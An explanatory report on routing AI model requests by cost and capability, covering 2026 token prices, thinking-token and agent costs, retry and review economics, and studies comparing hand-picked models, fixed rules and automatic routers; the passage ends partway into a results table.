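# Routing tasks between AI models by cost and capability, and why automatic selection is hard

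## Models, prices and the decision of which one to call

Model routing means choosing which of several AI language models should handle each request. The models on sale in late 2026 differ a good deal in ability and enormously in price, and many requests do not need the best one. A program that sent easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model would cost far less to run than one that used the expensive model throughout, with little loss of quality. Software that attempts this is a *router*, and the models it can choose from are its *model pool*. Routing is difficult because someone or something has to judge which requests are easy before any model has tried them.

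### How companies sell model use

AI companies charge developers by the *token*, a unit of text that Anthropic's *Pricing* page puts at about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. A 1,000-word document is therefore about 1,300 tokens. Developers pay one rate for input, which is everything the application sends to the model (instructions, documents, the conversation so far), and a higher rate for output, the text the model generates.

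Many models generate reasoning before they answer, and providers normally charge the same rate for these *thinking tokens* as for other output. Google, for example, labels the output column of its price list "including thinking tokens". The bill for a one-line answer can therefore include several thousand tokens that the user never reads.

Each of the large companies sells a range of models. Anthropic's range runs from Haiku, for simple high-volume jobs such as classification, through Sonnet and Opus to Fable, for the hardest technical work. OpenAI's equivalents are Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra. The table gives a cheap, a middle and a top model from each company, at the standard rates listed in Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* as of November 2026. The rate for GPT-6 Luna comes from a price history compiled in October in Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices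 by up to 80%*.

| | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Middle | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| Top | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |

The two companies charge the same at all three levels, and the top model costs 80 times as much as the cheap one. For a sense of scale, take a coding session with 50,000 tokens of input and 15,000 of output. It costs $1.00 on Fable 5.2, $0.25 on Sonnet 5.5 and a little over one cent on Haiku 5.5. (This assumes that all three models use the same number of tokens, which they generally won't.)

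The price of a model also depends on how it is used. Anthropic halves its rates for batch jobs that can wait, doubles them for a faster mode of Fable 5.2, and charges five times as much for Haiku 5.5 once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. A developer who picks Haiku for its low price and then sends it long documents may pay more than expected.

The wide price gap between the cheapest and most expensive models is recent. In mid-2026, Gergely estimated in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that a state-of-the-art model cost 10 to 20 times as much as a cheap, average one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, announced on June 26, 2026, ranged only from $1 per million input tokens (Luna) to $5 (Sol). Prices have since fallen at both ends of the range, but much further at the bottom, so the choice of model now changes the bill by a larger factor than it did in June.

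### Agents, and why they resend everything

Most of the money at stake is in agents. An *agent* is a model working in a loop with tools, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model either answers or asks for a tool, for instance a command that lists the files in a folder. If it asks for a tool, the software runs the command, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This goes on until the model produces a final message, which may take hundreds of tool calls. Each model call in the loop is a *turn*, and the full record of calls and tool results is the *trajectory*. (Bolin uses "turn" more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the final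 reply.)

Resending the conversation with every call quickly becomes expensive. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and each turn adds 2,000 more. The fiftieth call sends 108,000 tokens, and the fifty calls together send 2.95 million. At Sonnet 5.5's input price that is $5.90, nearly all of it for text already sent in earlier calls.

The *prompt cache* exists to avoid this. The provider stores its processing of text a model has read, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, it charges a much lower *cached-read price* for that part. With Sonnet 5.5's rates of $2.50 per million tokens to store text and $0.10 to reread it, the input in the example costs about $0.55 instead of $5.90. A model can't use another model's cache, so switching models mid-task means paying to process the conversation again.

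Woolf says cache reads make up 96% to 99% of a coding agent's token expenditure, and infers that a 75% cut in the cached-read price lowers the cost of using a model by 70% to 75%. The 96% to 99% range is believable as a share of tokens (it is 96% in the example above), but much less believable as a share of money, because cached reads are so cheap. In the example, they account for only about half of the input cost, and output is billed in addition.

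Caching also changes the price gap between models. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 for fresh input and for output, but Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens for both. For an agent that mostly rereads cached text, the price difference between the two models is therefore less than twofold.

### Who chooses, and where

The simplest policy is to use one default model for everything. Tomás Hernando Kofman, the chief executive of the routing company Not Diamond, says most companies do this and make the most powerful model their default (Goldman, 2026, *Why every company wants an AI model router right now*). He sells the alternative, so he has an interest in calling the habit wasteful. But a default need not be the top model. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most everyday coding and knowledge work.

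A person can also choose the model for each task, usually from a menu in a chat application or coding tool. They can use what they know about the task, but each choice takes some attention.

With a fixed rule, nobody has to choose a model for each request. Anthropic suggests using Haiku for easy jobs, Sonnet for most everyday production work and Opus for the hardest reasoning. A developer can write a similar rule into code, for example using Haiku to classify incoming emails and Sonnet to draft the replies. The rule sorts requests by a category the developer picked in advance, so it works about as well as that category predicts how hard each request is.

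An automatic router examines each request and tries to predict which model will handle it well. Not Diamond's router, for example, predicts the best model for an agent's next step from the complexity of the request, the conversation history and other signals. People in the industry use "router" loosely, and some products called routers only apply rules that a customer has written.

The developer's own code can make any of these choices, and so can a *gateway*, a service between the application and the companies that run the models. The application sends every request to one address and the gateway forwards it. The best-known gateway is OpenRouter, which according to Stripe covers more than 400 models from over 80 providers. A developer can instead name the model explicitly and use the gateway only for billing and protection against outages. Gergely found that one open-source gateway, Envoy,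 seemed to focus more on availability than on cost.

An AI company can also choose the model within its own product, where the customer may have little say. When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a query about cybersecurity or biology, most Claude applications automatically send it to an older Opus model for safety rather than to save money.

Where routing happens matters partly because it determines who gets the savings. The coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot both offer an "Auto" setting that selects a model for the user. Cursor charged a fixed price for Auto when Gergely looked at it in mid-2026, so Cursor kept any savings from picking a cheaper model. That price was lower than most of the alternatives, so users may still have benefited, but Cursor, unlike its users, had a financial reason to pick cheap models.

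### Why routing spread in 2026

Alarm about AI spending began with long agent runs. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can work for hours without supervision, and Goldman, writing in *Fortune* on August 9, 2026, describes developers who come back from lunch to find that an agent has spent thousands. In a survey she cites, 62% of organisations said that an unexpected AI expense had materially altered a business decision in the past year. Of those, 40% had taken the matter to their board and 33% had imposed an emergency spending freeze. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, who also benefits from the alarm, told her that nobody had budgets in place.

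Reliable access was a motive as well as cost. In the same article, Florian Douetteau, who runs the enterprise software company Dataiku, said that restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable model had made customers rethink their dependence on a single provider. A company that can already switch models can use another when one becomes unavailable.

AI companies responded to the worry about bills by cutting prices. On July 30 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) places the cut in the context of cheaper Chinese rivals and customers' growing wariness about costs. OpenAI and Anthropic both made further cuts in August and September. Woolf reproduces data from Vercel, another gateway company, showing that total spending rose even as the average cost per token fell to 43.3% of its April 2026 level.

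Routing companies grew fast over the same months. Investors valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion in May, according to Channel Insider's *Stripe Agrees to Acquire OpenRouter in Reported $7.5B Deal* (2026). On August 19 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it. Neither side disclosed the terms, but press reports collected in SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) gave prices ranging from above $7 billion to above $8 billion. When it announced the sale, OpenRouter (2026) said it handled more than 10 trillion tokens a day for over 10 million developers and companies. Stripe announced on November 10 that it had completed the purchase, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026).

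Late in August, Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* relayed a report that Meta was working on a competing router named Switchboard, which it might use to lower its own AI costs. Axios also argued that routing turns models into commodities and so threatens the margins of the companies that make the best ones. Semafor's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026) suggested that OpenRouter's own business could face the same threat.

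### Three yardsticks

None of this growth is evidence that automatic routers choose well. Testing that requires something to compare them with, and a simple case helps. Take a *weak model* that succeeds on 70% of tasks at $0.10 each, and a *strong model* that succeeds on 90% at $0.50 each. (The labels are relative: they mean only the cheaper, less capable model and the dearer, more capable model in a given comparison.)

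The *best single model* is the one that scores highest when it handles every request. Here that is the strong model, which succeeds on 90% of tasks at $0.50 per task. Achieving this result doesn't require a router.

The *random mix at equal cost* is a control that assigns requests to models by chance while spending the same as the router under test. If a coin flip sends half the tasks to each model, the average cost is $0.30 and the success rate is 80%. More generally, if a share *p* of tasks goes to the strong model, then

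- cost per task = $0.10 + $0.40 × *p*
- success rate = 70% + 20% × *p*

so each extra ten cents per task buys five more percentage points of success, with no intelligence involved. A router that spends $0.30 must beat 80% to show any skill, and one that spends $0.20 must beat 75%. This control is easy to leave out, and leaving it out flatters the router. A product that cuts the bill by 40% compared with the strong model, and loses only ten points of success, may sound like a good piece of engineering. The coin does exactly as well.

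The *oracle* is an imaginary router that always sends a request to the cheapest model that will answer it correctly. No real router can beat it. Its performance depends on whether the models fail on the same tasks, which can't be determined from their two success rates. If the strong model can do everything the weak one can, the oracle gives the weak model the 70% of tasks it can do and the strong model the 20% that only the strong one can do. It sends the remaining 10%, which neither can do, to the weak model because failing there is cheaper. It succeeds on 90% of tasks at an average cost of $0.18 per task. If the weak model instead succeeds on every task the strong one gets wrong, the oracle succeeds on 100% of tasks at an average cost of $0.22.

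So a router that reached 84% at $0.30 would beat chance by four points. It would still score at least six points below what perfect foresight could achieve for less money, and six points below using the strong model every time.

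## What a finished task costs

The running example gives the weak model a cost of $0.10 per task and the strong model $0.50. Nobody can read figures like these off a price list. A price list gives the cost of a token, and models use very different numbers of tokens for the same job. Some attempts also fail, and somebody may have to spend time finding out which ones. What a developer pays for a usable result is roughly

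- (tokens read + tokens written, including thinking, each at its price + the cost of checking) × the number of attempts.

Even a single model can use different numbers of tokens on the same task. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* describes two sessions that fix the same bug. In one, the agent reads the failing test and the file it covers, makes the edit and finishes in a few turns. In the other, it searches the whole project and opens a dozen files before reaching the same two, then keeps all of them in its context for every later turn.

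### Thinking tokens

Differences between models are larger, and most of them come from thinking. LiteLLM, which sells routing software, ran 300 prompts through three of Google's Gemini models for its *Auto Routing Benchmark*. The prompts were 120 chat messages, 90 coding problems, and 90 maths and knowledge questions whose answers a program can check.

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (cheap) | Gemini 3 Flash (middle) | Flagship |
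|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of all 300 prompts | $0.25 | about $3.50 | $9.32 |
| Thinking tokens | none | 981,308 | 581,883 |
| Correct, of 90 checkable questions | 81 | 63 | 82 |

The middle model, Gemini 3 Flash, cost 14.1 times as much as the cheap one and did worse. Of the 22 questions that only one of the two got right, the cheap model answered 20. At Gemini 3 Flash's output price of $3 per million tokens, its thinking tokens cost about $2.94, or roughly 85% of its bill. The flagship's output price is four times as high, but it cost only 2.7 times as much to run because it used fewer thinking tokens.

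LiteLLM has a commercial interest in showing that model choice is tricky, and it collected only one answer per prompt. But scoring the checkable questions didn't require anyone's judgement, and *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, independently found that Gemini 3 Flash generated the most tokens of three Gemini models, nearly all of them reasoning tokens. In LiteLLM's data, the cheap model was good enough for 90% of the checkable questions but only half of the chat prompts.

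For most reasoning models, thinking accounts for the bulk of the cost. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reported that it made up a median of 94.7% of the cost across runs with reasoning switched on. Developers can usually adjust the amount of thinking with an "effort" setting, but the same study found that higher effort often improved accuracy only slightly.

The effort setting can affect cost in unexpected ways. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 the 30 problems of a 2026 American maths competition, five times with effort explicitly set to high and five times with the setting left out. Anthropic's documentation gives high as the default, so the two requests should have been equivalent. Calls with the explicit setting cost $0.080 each, compared with $0.070 for calls without it. Accuracy was 139 of 150 with the setting and 137 without it, a difference too small to mean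 anything.

### When the lower list price means the higher bill

If thinking varies this much, the model with the lower price can easily cost more to use. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by comparing every pair of eight reasoning models on 12 sets of tasks, including competition maths, science questions, programming and agent work. In 32% of the 336 comparisons, the model with the lower list price (input price plus output price) cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its total cost was 38% higher.

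The first version of the study, from March, illustrates the mechanism with a single lottery problem. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved it correctly, with similar reasoning and final answers of similar length. But GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, so Gemini's answer cost about 2.5 times as much despite its lower list price. When Chen and colleagues recalculated all the bills without charging for thinking tokens, the average number of reversals per task set fell from 6.1 to 1.8, out of 28 pairs.

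The widest reversal, a factor of 28, needs careful interpretation because it compares Gemini 3 Flash with thinking always on to Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking off. On the same questions, Gemini 3 Flash cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, which also used thinking. The study examines cost separately from accuracy, so it can't show which model was better value. The order of list prices matched the order of actual costs about two times in three, so list prices are still a useful guide.

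Reversals, where the model with the lower token price costs more per finished task, probably happen mostly between models with similar prices. Haiku 5.5 would have to use about 80 times as many tokens as Fable 5.2 to cost as much.

### Agents that take the long way round

An agent's cost depends on how many turns it takes as well as how much thinking it does. Chen and colleagues found that one model could take ten times as many turns as another on the same task. In a recent example, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash has a lower price per token than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its total cost on agent tasks was 75% higher, according to measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported by The Decoder.

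Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software bugs for *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and solved the fewest tasks. The models that used more tokens repeatedly reopened and re-edited the same files. Models generally used more tokens on the 100 bugs that none of them could fix than on the 230 that all of them fixed, apparently because they don't detect when they are stuck. The difference, which the customer pays for, was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2.

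Developers also cannot easily tell in advance what a task will cost. On the same bug, a model's most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest. Human experts' difficulty ratings and the models' own forecasts both predicted token use only weakly, and the models' forecasts were too low.

*Pairing Matters* (2026), an October study, looked at 18 combinations of a lightweight model and the agent software around it. Thirteen used more tokens per solved coding task than either of two frontier models, though the study estimated the frontier figures rather than running those models itself. A small model can use more tokens and still be cheaper. If its tokens cost a tenth as much, for example, it can use five times as many for half the price.

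In some settings, token prices are a decent guide to the cost of a finished task. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), cost followed token prices more closely than token counts. Of the models running in Claude Code, Fable 5.1 used the fewest input tokens and cost the most, while DeepSeek V4 produced the most output tokens and cost the least. Prices did not predict quality there, however. Fable 5.1 succeeded 64% of the time and cost more than twice as much as either Opus 5 (81%) or Opus 5.5 (77%).

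### Retries and the person who checks

So far these are costs per attempt. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds, which gives the expected cost of one correct result. A model that succeeds 70% of the time needs 1/0.7, or about 1.43, attempts on average. For the running example, with retries until something works:

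- weak model: $0.10 ÷ 0.7 = about $0.14
- strong model: $0.50 ÷ 0.9 = about $0.56

The weak model is much cheaper per accepted result if checking its attempts costs nothing. Checking may be nearly free for code with a good set of tests, but it isn't for a legal memo. If a person has to check every attempt, each accepted result costs (attempt + check) ÷ success rate.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Weak model | Strong model |
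|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.14 | $0.56 |
| $1.30 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $5.00 | $7.29 | $6.11 |

The two models cost the same per finished task when a check costs $1.30, which is 78 seconds of work for someone whose time costs $60 an hour. If checks take longer than that, the strong model is cheaper, even though each attempt costs five times as much.

The same sum can be done with real measurements. *SWE Atlas* (2026) ran coding agents on tasks that involved answering questions about a codebase or writing tests for it. Gemini 3 Flash passed about 15% of the time at $0.35 per task, GPT 5.3 Codex about 35% at $1.15, and GPT 5.4 about 40% at $1.90. With free checking, a success costs about $2.33, $3.29 and $4.75 respectively, so the cheapest model comes out ahead. If a check costs more than about 25 cents, Codex beats Gemini 3 Flash. GPT 5.4 overtakes Codex only once a check costs more than about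 $4.10. (The inputs are approximate, so these thresholds are too.)

Reviewing a model's work can take much longer than producing it. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on real professional tasks, estimates how long experts need to do each task and to review a model's attempt. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reworks those numbers. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft. GPT-5 produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's own work 39% of the time. Retrying until a draft is preferred therefore takes (4.5 + 109) ÷ 0.39, or about 291 minutes on average, which is only 1.39 times as fast as the expert working alone. Even an instant, perfect model couldn't make this workflow more than 3.7 times as fast, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes on review. The 39% rate probably understates how many drafts are usable, since a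 draft can be worse than an expert's work and still be acceptable.

Often the person fixes a bad result instead of asking for another. The task then costs one attempt, one check and, if the attempt fails, one repair. In the running example, the strong model costs 40 cents more per task and needs 20 fewer repairs per hundred tasks, so each avoided repair costs $2. If a repair takes more than $2 of somebody's time, the strong model is cheaper. If nobody checks the results, the strong model is cheaper when a wrong answer does more than $2 of damage.

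These costs are easy to miss. According to the essay *Reasoning-Model Arbitrage* (2026), a typical dashboard adds up tokens by call, so retries look like separate requests. The dashboard also leaves out the human time spent on failures.

### Retries that never succeed

The retry arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, so a model that fails a task is as likely to succeed on its next try as it was before. Erol and colleagues make this assumption about one model on one problem, where it is reasonable. The running example applies it to a mixture of tasks, where it may not hold. A 70% success rate could mean that the weak model has a 70% chance on each task, or that it always solves seven tasks in ten and never solves the other three.

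Real models seem to be closer to the second case, at least on short tasks. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) repeated a set of requests 20 times and found that 78% to 90% of outcomes, depending on the model, never changed. These were single tool calls, and results on longer jobs can vary more. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an agent on low effort fixed one bug 47% of the time. But a developer who retries a failed request should expect to pay for the same failure again more often than not.

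If failures are permanent, $0.14 is still the average spending per success, because a hundred attempts cost $10 and produce 70 good results. But it is no longer the cost of getting any given task done, since someone or something else has to do the remaining 30.

### What teams do by default

Few companies seem to work any of this out. Chen and colleagues say that the practitioners they spoke to often compare models directly by list price. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed a dozen enterprise teams and found that they overspend by defaulting to large, widely used models. This evidence is fairly weak because they don't say how they chose the teams or how large the overspending was, and they were introducing a router. Not Diamond's chief executive says the same of most companies, but he also has an interest in promoting routing.

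Companies run seven models on average, according to a survey by the networking vendor F5 discussed on Pop Goes the Stack's *Model routing isn’t load balancing (And that’s why you’re not ready)*. This is consistent with the interviews, because a company can use seven models and still have one fixed default in each application.

Whether defaulting to a large model is wasteful depends on how much money failures lose. In Agarwal and colleagues' test of 9,746 tool calls, GPT-5.4 cost 1.7 times as much as GPT-5.3-chat and got slightly fewer right, so a team that defaulted to GPT-5.4 for this kind of work would be wasting money. The choice between GPT-5.3-chat and the much smaller GPT-5-nano is less clear. GPT-5.3-chat cost about 23 times as much and was right 75.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for GPT-5-nano, but calls are so cheap that each additional correct one cost about 8 cents. For an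 agent that places stock orders, it is worth paying that much to avoid a wrong order.

### One strong model, or a mixture

The best argument for paying for one strong model is that its price is often small compared with the value of its users' time. Eisele (2026), a working developer, makes this point in *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say*. A cheap model stretches the budget, but repeated explanations and corrections can use up both the saving and the developer's time, so Eisele wants to compare what it costs to reach an acceptable change.

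The gateway company Manifest launched a router in March 2026 and deprecated it in June. Perez (2026), in *Everyone is building LLM routers, we deprecated ours*, reports mixed results across 7,000 users and argues that most of them would do better with one model they know well, because unpredictable behaviour makes everything around the model harder to maintain. Perez gives no cost figures, and Manifest's router only sorted prompts into four levels of complexity, so its failure is weak evidence about better routers. A company that takes this advice still has to find out which model is strongest for its work, and in the robotics study that wasn't the most expensive one.

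The argument for using a mix of models is that averages hide how much tasks differ. Erol and colleagues calculated the cost of a correct answer when a human expert does whatever the model can't. On two-digit addition, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as the small Llama-3.1-8B, with no benefit. On competition maths problems, a correct answer cost $15.33 with the small model and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini, because the expert had to do so much of the work when the small model was used. Those models are old now, but none of them was the right choice for both tasks. Anthropic's advice to match the model to the difficulty of the task rests on the same reasoning.

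The savings from mixing models again depend on the cost of checking. Suppose the weak model tries each task first and the strong model redoes the ones it fails, always successfully. If checking each attempt costs $5, a success on the weak model saves 40 cents and a failure wastes $5.10, so the weak model is worth trying only on tasks where it fails less than about 7% of the time. If checks are free, a failure wastes only 10 cents, and the weak model is worth trying even when it fails almost 80% of the time.

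## Choosing a model by hand or by fixed rule

Mixing models saves money when someone can predict which tasks the weak model will fail. A person can do this task by task, or a developer can write a rule in advance. Lambert (2026), in *Smart routing for AI applications*, describes such rules as working from metadata before the request reaches any AI model. This metadata can include which feature of the application sent the request, who the customer is or how long the text is. Applying the rule costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time.

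How much a fixed rule helps depends on how well its categories separate the tasks the weak model can do from those it can't. Suppose half the tasks in the running example are emails to classify and half are bugs to fix. The weak model succeeds on 90% of the emails but only 50% of the bugs, which still averages 70%, and the strong model succeeds on 90% of both. A rule that sends emails to the weak model and bugs to the strong one succeeds on 90% of tasks at $0.30, while a coin flip at the same cost gets 80%. If the weak model instead succeeds on 70% of each, the rule also gets 80%, no better than the coin flip.

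### The rules developers write

Most rules choose a model by task type. *Understanding LLM Token Usage*, a guide on Cursor's user forum, suggests simple models for jobs like checking logs and stronger ones only for complex coding. Anuma, a consumer chat app, also chooses by task type for all its users. According to Anuma's *The Default Effect* (2026), the app's "auto" setting sorts messages into five types: messages with an image, requests to make an image, coding, reasoning and general conversation. In July, it sent general messages to GPT-5.6 Luna, and coding and reasoning messages to Claude Sonnet 5.

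Prompt length is even easier to measure. *Modellrouter* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the example of a feature that summarises users' texts. Most are three lines long and any model can handle them, but occasionally a user submits a 40-page document with nested tables. Length works as a guide to difficulty there because the task is always the same. It works much less well across different tasks, since a one-line request for a proof can be harder than correcting the spelling in a long letter.

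Rules based on the customer usually have nothing to do with how difficult the task is. A company might give paying customers a better model than free users, or keep some customers' data away from certain providers. Anuma's private mode, for instance, uses only open-weight models, whose developers publish them for others to run. Administrators on Anthropic's enterprise plans can similarly set a different default model for each staff role.

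Programmers also split jobs by stage, with a strong model planning the work and a cheaper one carrying it out. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, Claude Code's "opusplan" setting uses Opus in plan mode and switches to Sonnet when the agent starts to write the code. The argument for the split is that a plan is short and everything afterwards depends on it, while carrying it out takes most of the tokens.

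Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5. If planning makes up a fifth of an all-Opus bill, having Opus plan and Sonnet write the code saves about 40%, before counting the cost of losing the prompt cache each time the session changes models. But Sonnet is the weaker coder. On Cursor's own coding benchmark in November, Opus 5.5 on medium effort scored 50.0% at $2.85 per task, and Sonnet 5.5 on high effort scored 43.8% at $1.41. The split makes sense if a good plan closes most of that gap, which is plausible, but Anthropic argues for the setting without providing a measurement.

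The effect of the same setting, opusplan, can also depend on the user. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud get Opus 5.5 for the plan but Sonnet 4.5, a much older model, for the code. Claude Code's default on the cheaper subscriptions used to be Sonnet 5, so opusplan let those users pay more for better planning. The default is now Opus 5.5, so opusplan is now a way for them to spend less.

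Developers can also use *delegation*, keeping the main conversation on one model and giving side jobs, such as searching a codebase or running tests, to cheaper helpers. Coding tools call these helpers subagents. In Claude Code, some subagents inherit the main conversation's model, so a developer who switches to Opus for a hard problem also pays Opus prices for their searches, unless the subagent's definition names a smaller model. On June 29, 81% of Cursor's power users used subagents, compared with 15% of users in its median band. Some of that gap exists because Cursor defines power users by how many tokens they consume, and using subagents consumes tokens.

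### What a person knows, and what a person gets wrong

A person choosing a model by hand often knows how serious a mistake would be. Changing a retry limit is harmless in a demo and possibly expensive in a payment system, but the request may be worded the same way in both. Cloudflare's router, released in beta in October, tries to estimate the stakes from the request, along with its complexity, ambiguity and dependence on context. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that practitioners doubt whether the router can still judge the stakes late in a long agent session. Forty turns in, the latest message may be "yes, go ahead", which doesn't show that the agent is about to alter a live database.

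A person also knows the codebase. Eisele imagines a Java service that creates duplicate orders after a timeout. Finding the retry setting may be easy, but establishing what happened after the receiving service saved the order takes investigation. A developer who has worked on the service may guess this difficulty from the bug report, before a router has any evidence of it.

A model that fails a request will usually fail it again, so a developer who remembers that Sonnet broke a module yesterday has good reason to use another model on it today. Software could keep such a record, but only if something marks the attempt as a failure, and automated tests often miss the problems that most commonly make developers step in. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons they gave for stepping in were that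 the agent had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way (65%) and that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%).

People still choose models out of habit, and the tools encourage it. Pressing Enter in Claude Code's model menu switches the model and saves it as the default for later sessions. Someone who picks the most expensive model for one hard bug can easily keep using it the following week for simple tasks such as renaming variables.

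People's impressions of models also go out of date quickly. Claude Code's own default on the Anthropic API moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 in less than a year. A developer who assumes that the dearest model is the best would do badly on Cursor's November ranking, where Gemini 4 Neon scored 63.7% at $6.54 per task and Fable 5.2 scored 56.5% at $10.51. (Cursor warns that small differences may be noise, but this one isn't small.)

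New models attract people partly because they are new. In *What It Takes To Trust Automatic Model Routing*, Eisele (2026) admits to wanting to try each one because a release always carries a promise. He cites a study of novelty bias in which 48 people used pairs of functionally identical products, including chatbots, with one presented as old and the other as new. He notes that these were general users in brief sessions, so the study doesn't show how strong the effect is for professional developers on sustained work.

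Finally, choosing a model takes effort. GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* describes the feature as a way to "reduce the mental load of choosing a model", and developers probably do feel that load. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers already rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as tracking changes across files, as very or extremely demanding.

### What people actually choose

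Most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they choose models deliberately. Only 27% said they usually keep the tool's default model, while 73% said they match the model to the difficulty of the task, 59% match it to specific capabilities, and 41% use different models at different stages. The respondents were recruited through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, and half use agents every day, so these self-reports probably overstate how carefully developers in general choose models.

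Usage data suggest that people match models to tasks, but only a little. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat product and a million from its developer interface, the API, over one week in February. Among paying chat users, Opus, then the top model, accounted for 51% of all usage, 55% of coding and 45% of education. Anthropic also estimated the hourly wage of people who do each task for a living. In chat, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10, which implies a difference of only about 7.5 points between a $20-an-hour task and a $70-an-hour one. On the API, it rose by 2.8 points for every extra $10.

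Wages are a rough proxy for difficulty, and we can't tell from the data whether any particular choice was right. For example, students may avoid Opus because they worry about usage limits rather than because Sonnet is good enough. Price seems to matter less to businesses. In an earlier report, Anthropic found that API customers were only weakly sensitive to price, and that their most common tasks tended to be the more expensive ones.

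Many applications use only one model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses OpenRouter data running to April, found that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month. Developers who use one model may have tested several and kept the best.

Consumers seem happy to stop choosing models themselves. When Anuma introduced its auto setting in March, people left the model selector alone for 11% of messages. By July that share was 87%. The number of people who ever picked a model by hand fell from about 2,200 to about 900 over the same period, while the number of people sending messages grew fivefold. The 9% of users who still chose sent 28% of all messages, but only 13% of messages carried a manual choice, so even these users must have left the selector alone for more than half of their messages. Anuma calls its data directional because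 its users are mostly on phones and need a crypto wallet to sign in. It also didn't measure whether the answers got better or worse.

None of this shows whether people choose well. There appears to be no controlled experiment that compares people's choices with a router's, or with the best single model, on the same tasks. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could have every model attempt every task, ask developers beforehand which model they would use, and compare their picks with a random mix of models at equal cost. Existing tests of routers don't fill the gap either. *RouteJudge* (2026) notes that they check whether a router picked the model that scores best on a benchmark, which may not be the one real users would prefer given its cost and speed.

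### A rule that worked

Fixed rules are easier to test than choices made by hand. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 models the same 294 questions in English, Korean and Hindi. The questions covered seven types of task, including maths, coding, extracting data from documents and calling tools. Lee ran each question twice and counted it as correct only if the model got it right both times.

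The best single model, Claude Opus 5, answered 245 questions correctly. An oracle would have answered 274, so routing could add at most 29. Giving each task type its own model gains 21 of those 29, and splitting the types by language gains two more. The table of rules Lee finally adopted, which picks the cheaper model in near-ties, got 262 correct answers for $3.33, while Opus 5 cost $7.69.

The table got more answers right for less than half the money, but the test conditions favored it. Lee chose the table using the same 294 questions that were used to score it, with no separate test set. All the questions of each type also came from a single source, so a type like "coding" was more uniform than in real traffic. When Lee reran the identical setup, 5.37% of the individual scores changed, which is only slightly less than the table's lead of 17 questions, or 5.8% of the total.

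### A rule that failed

LiteLLM ran a more careful test, and rules did much worse. It ran each of the 300 prompts once on each of the three Gemini models whose costs had differed so much from their list prices, and stored the 900 answers. Each routing strategy then chose one of the three stored answers for each prompt, so no strategy could win because a model happened to do better on its run. LiteLLM did all its tuning on a separate set of 100 prompts.

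LiteLLM tested two kinds of router. The rule-based router picks a model by scoring each prompt's complexity, mostly from features such as code or words that indicate a need for reasoning. The similarity-based router compares the prompt with labelled examples and uses the flagship model when no example meets a set similarity threshold. As a control, LiteLLM shuffled the tuned rule's model choices among the prompts, which produced a random mix at almost equal cost.

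LiteLLM scored the answers to the 90 checkable questions and also had another company's model blindly compare each of the 300 answers with the flagship's. In the table, a 50% win rate means the answers were judged as good as the flagship's.

| Strategy | Cost | Correct, of 90 | Win rate against flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship for everything | $9.32 | 82 | 50.0% |
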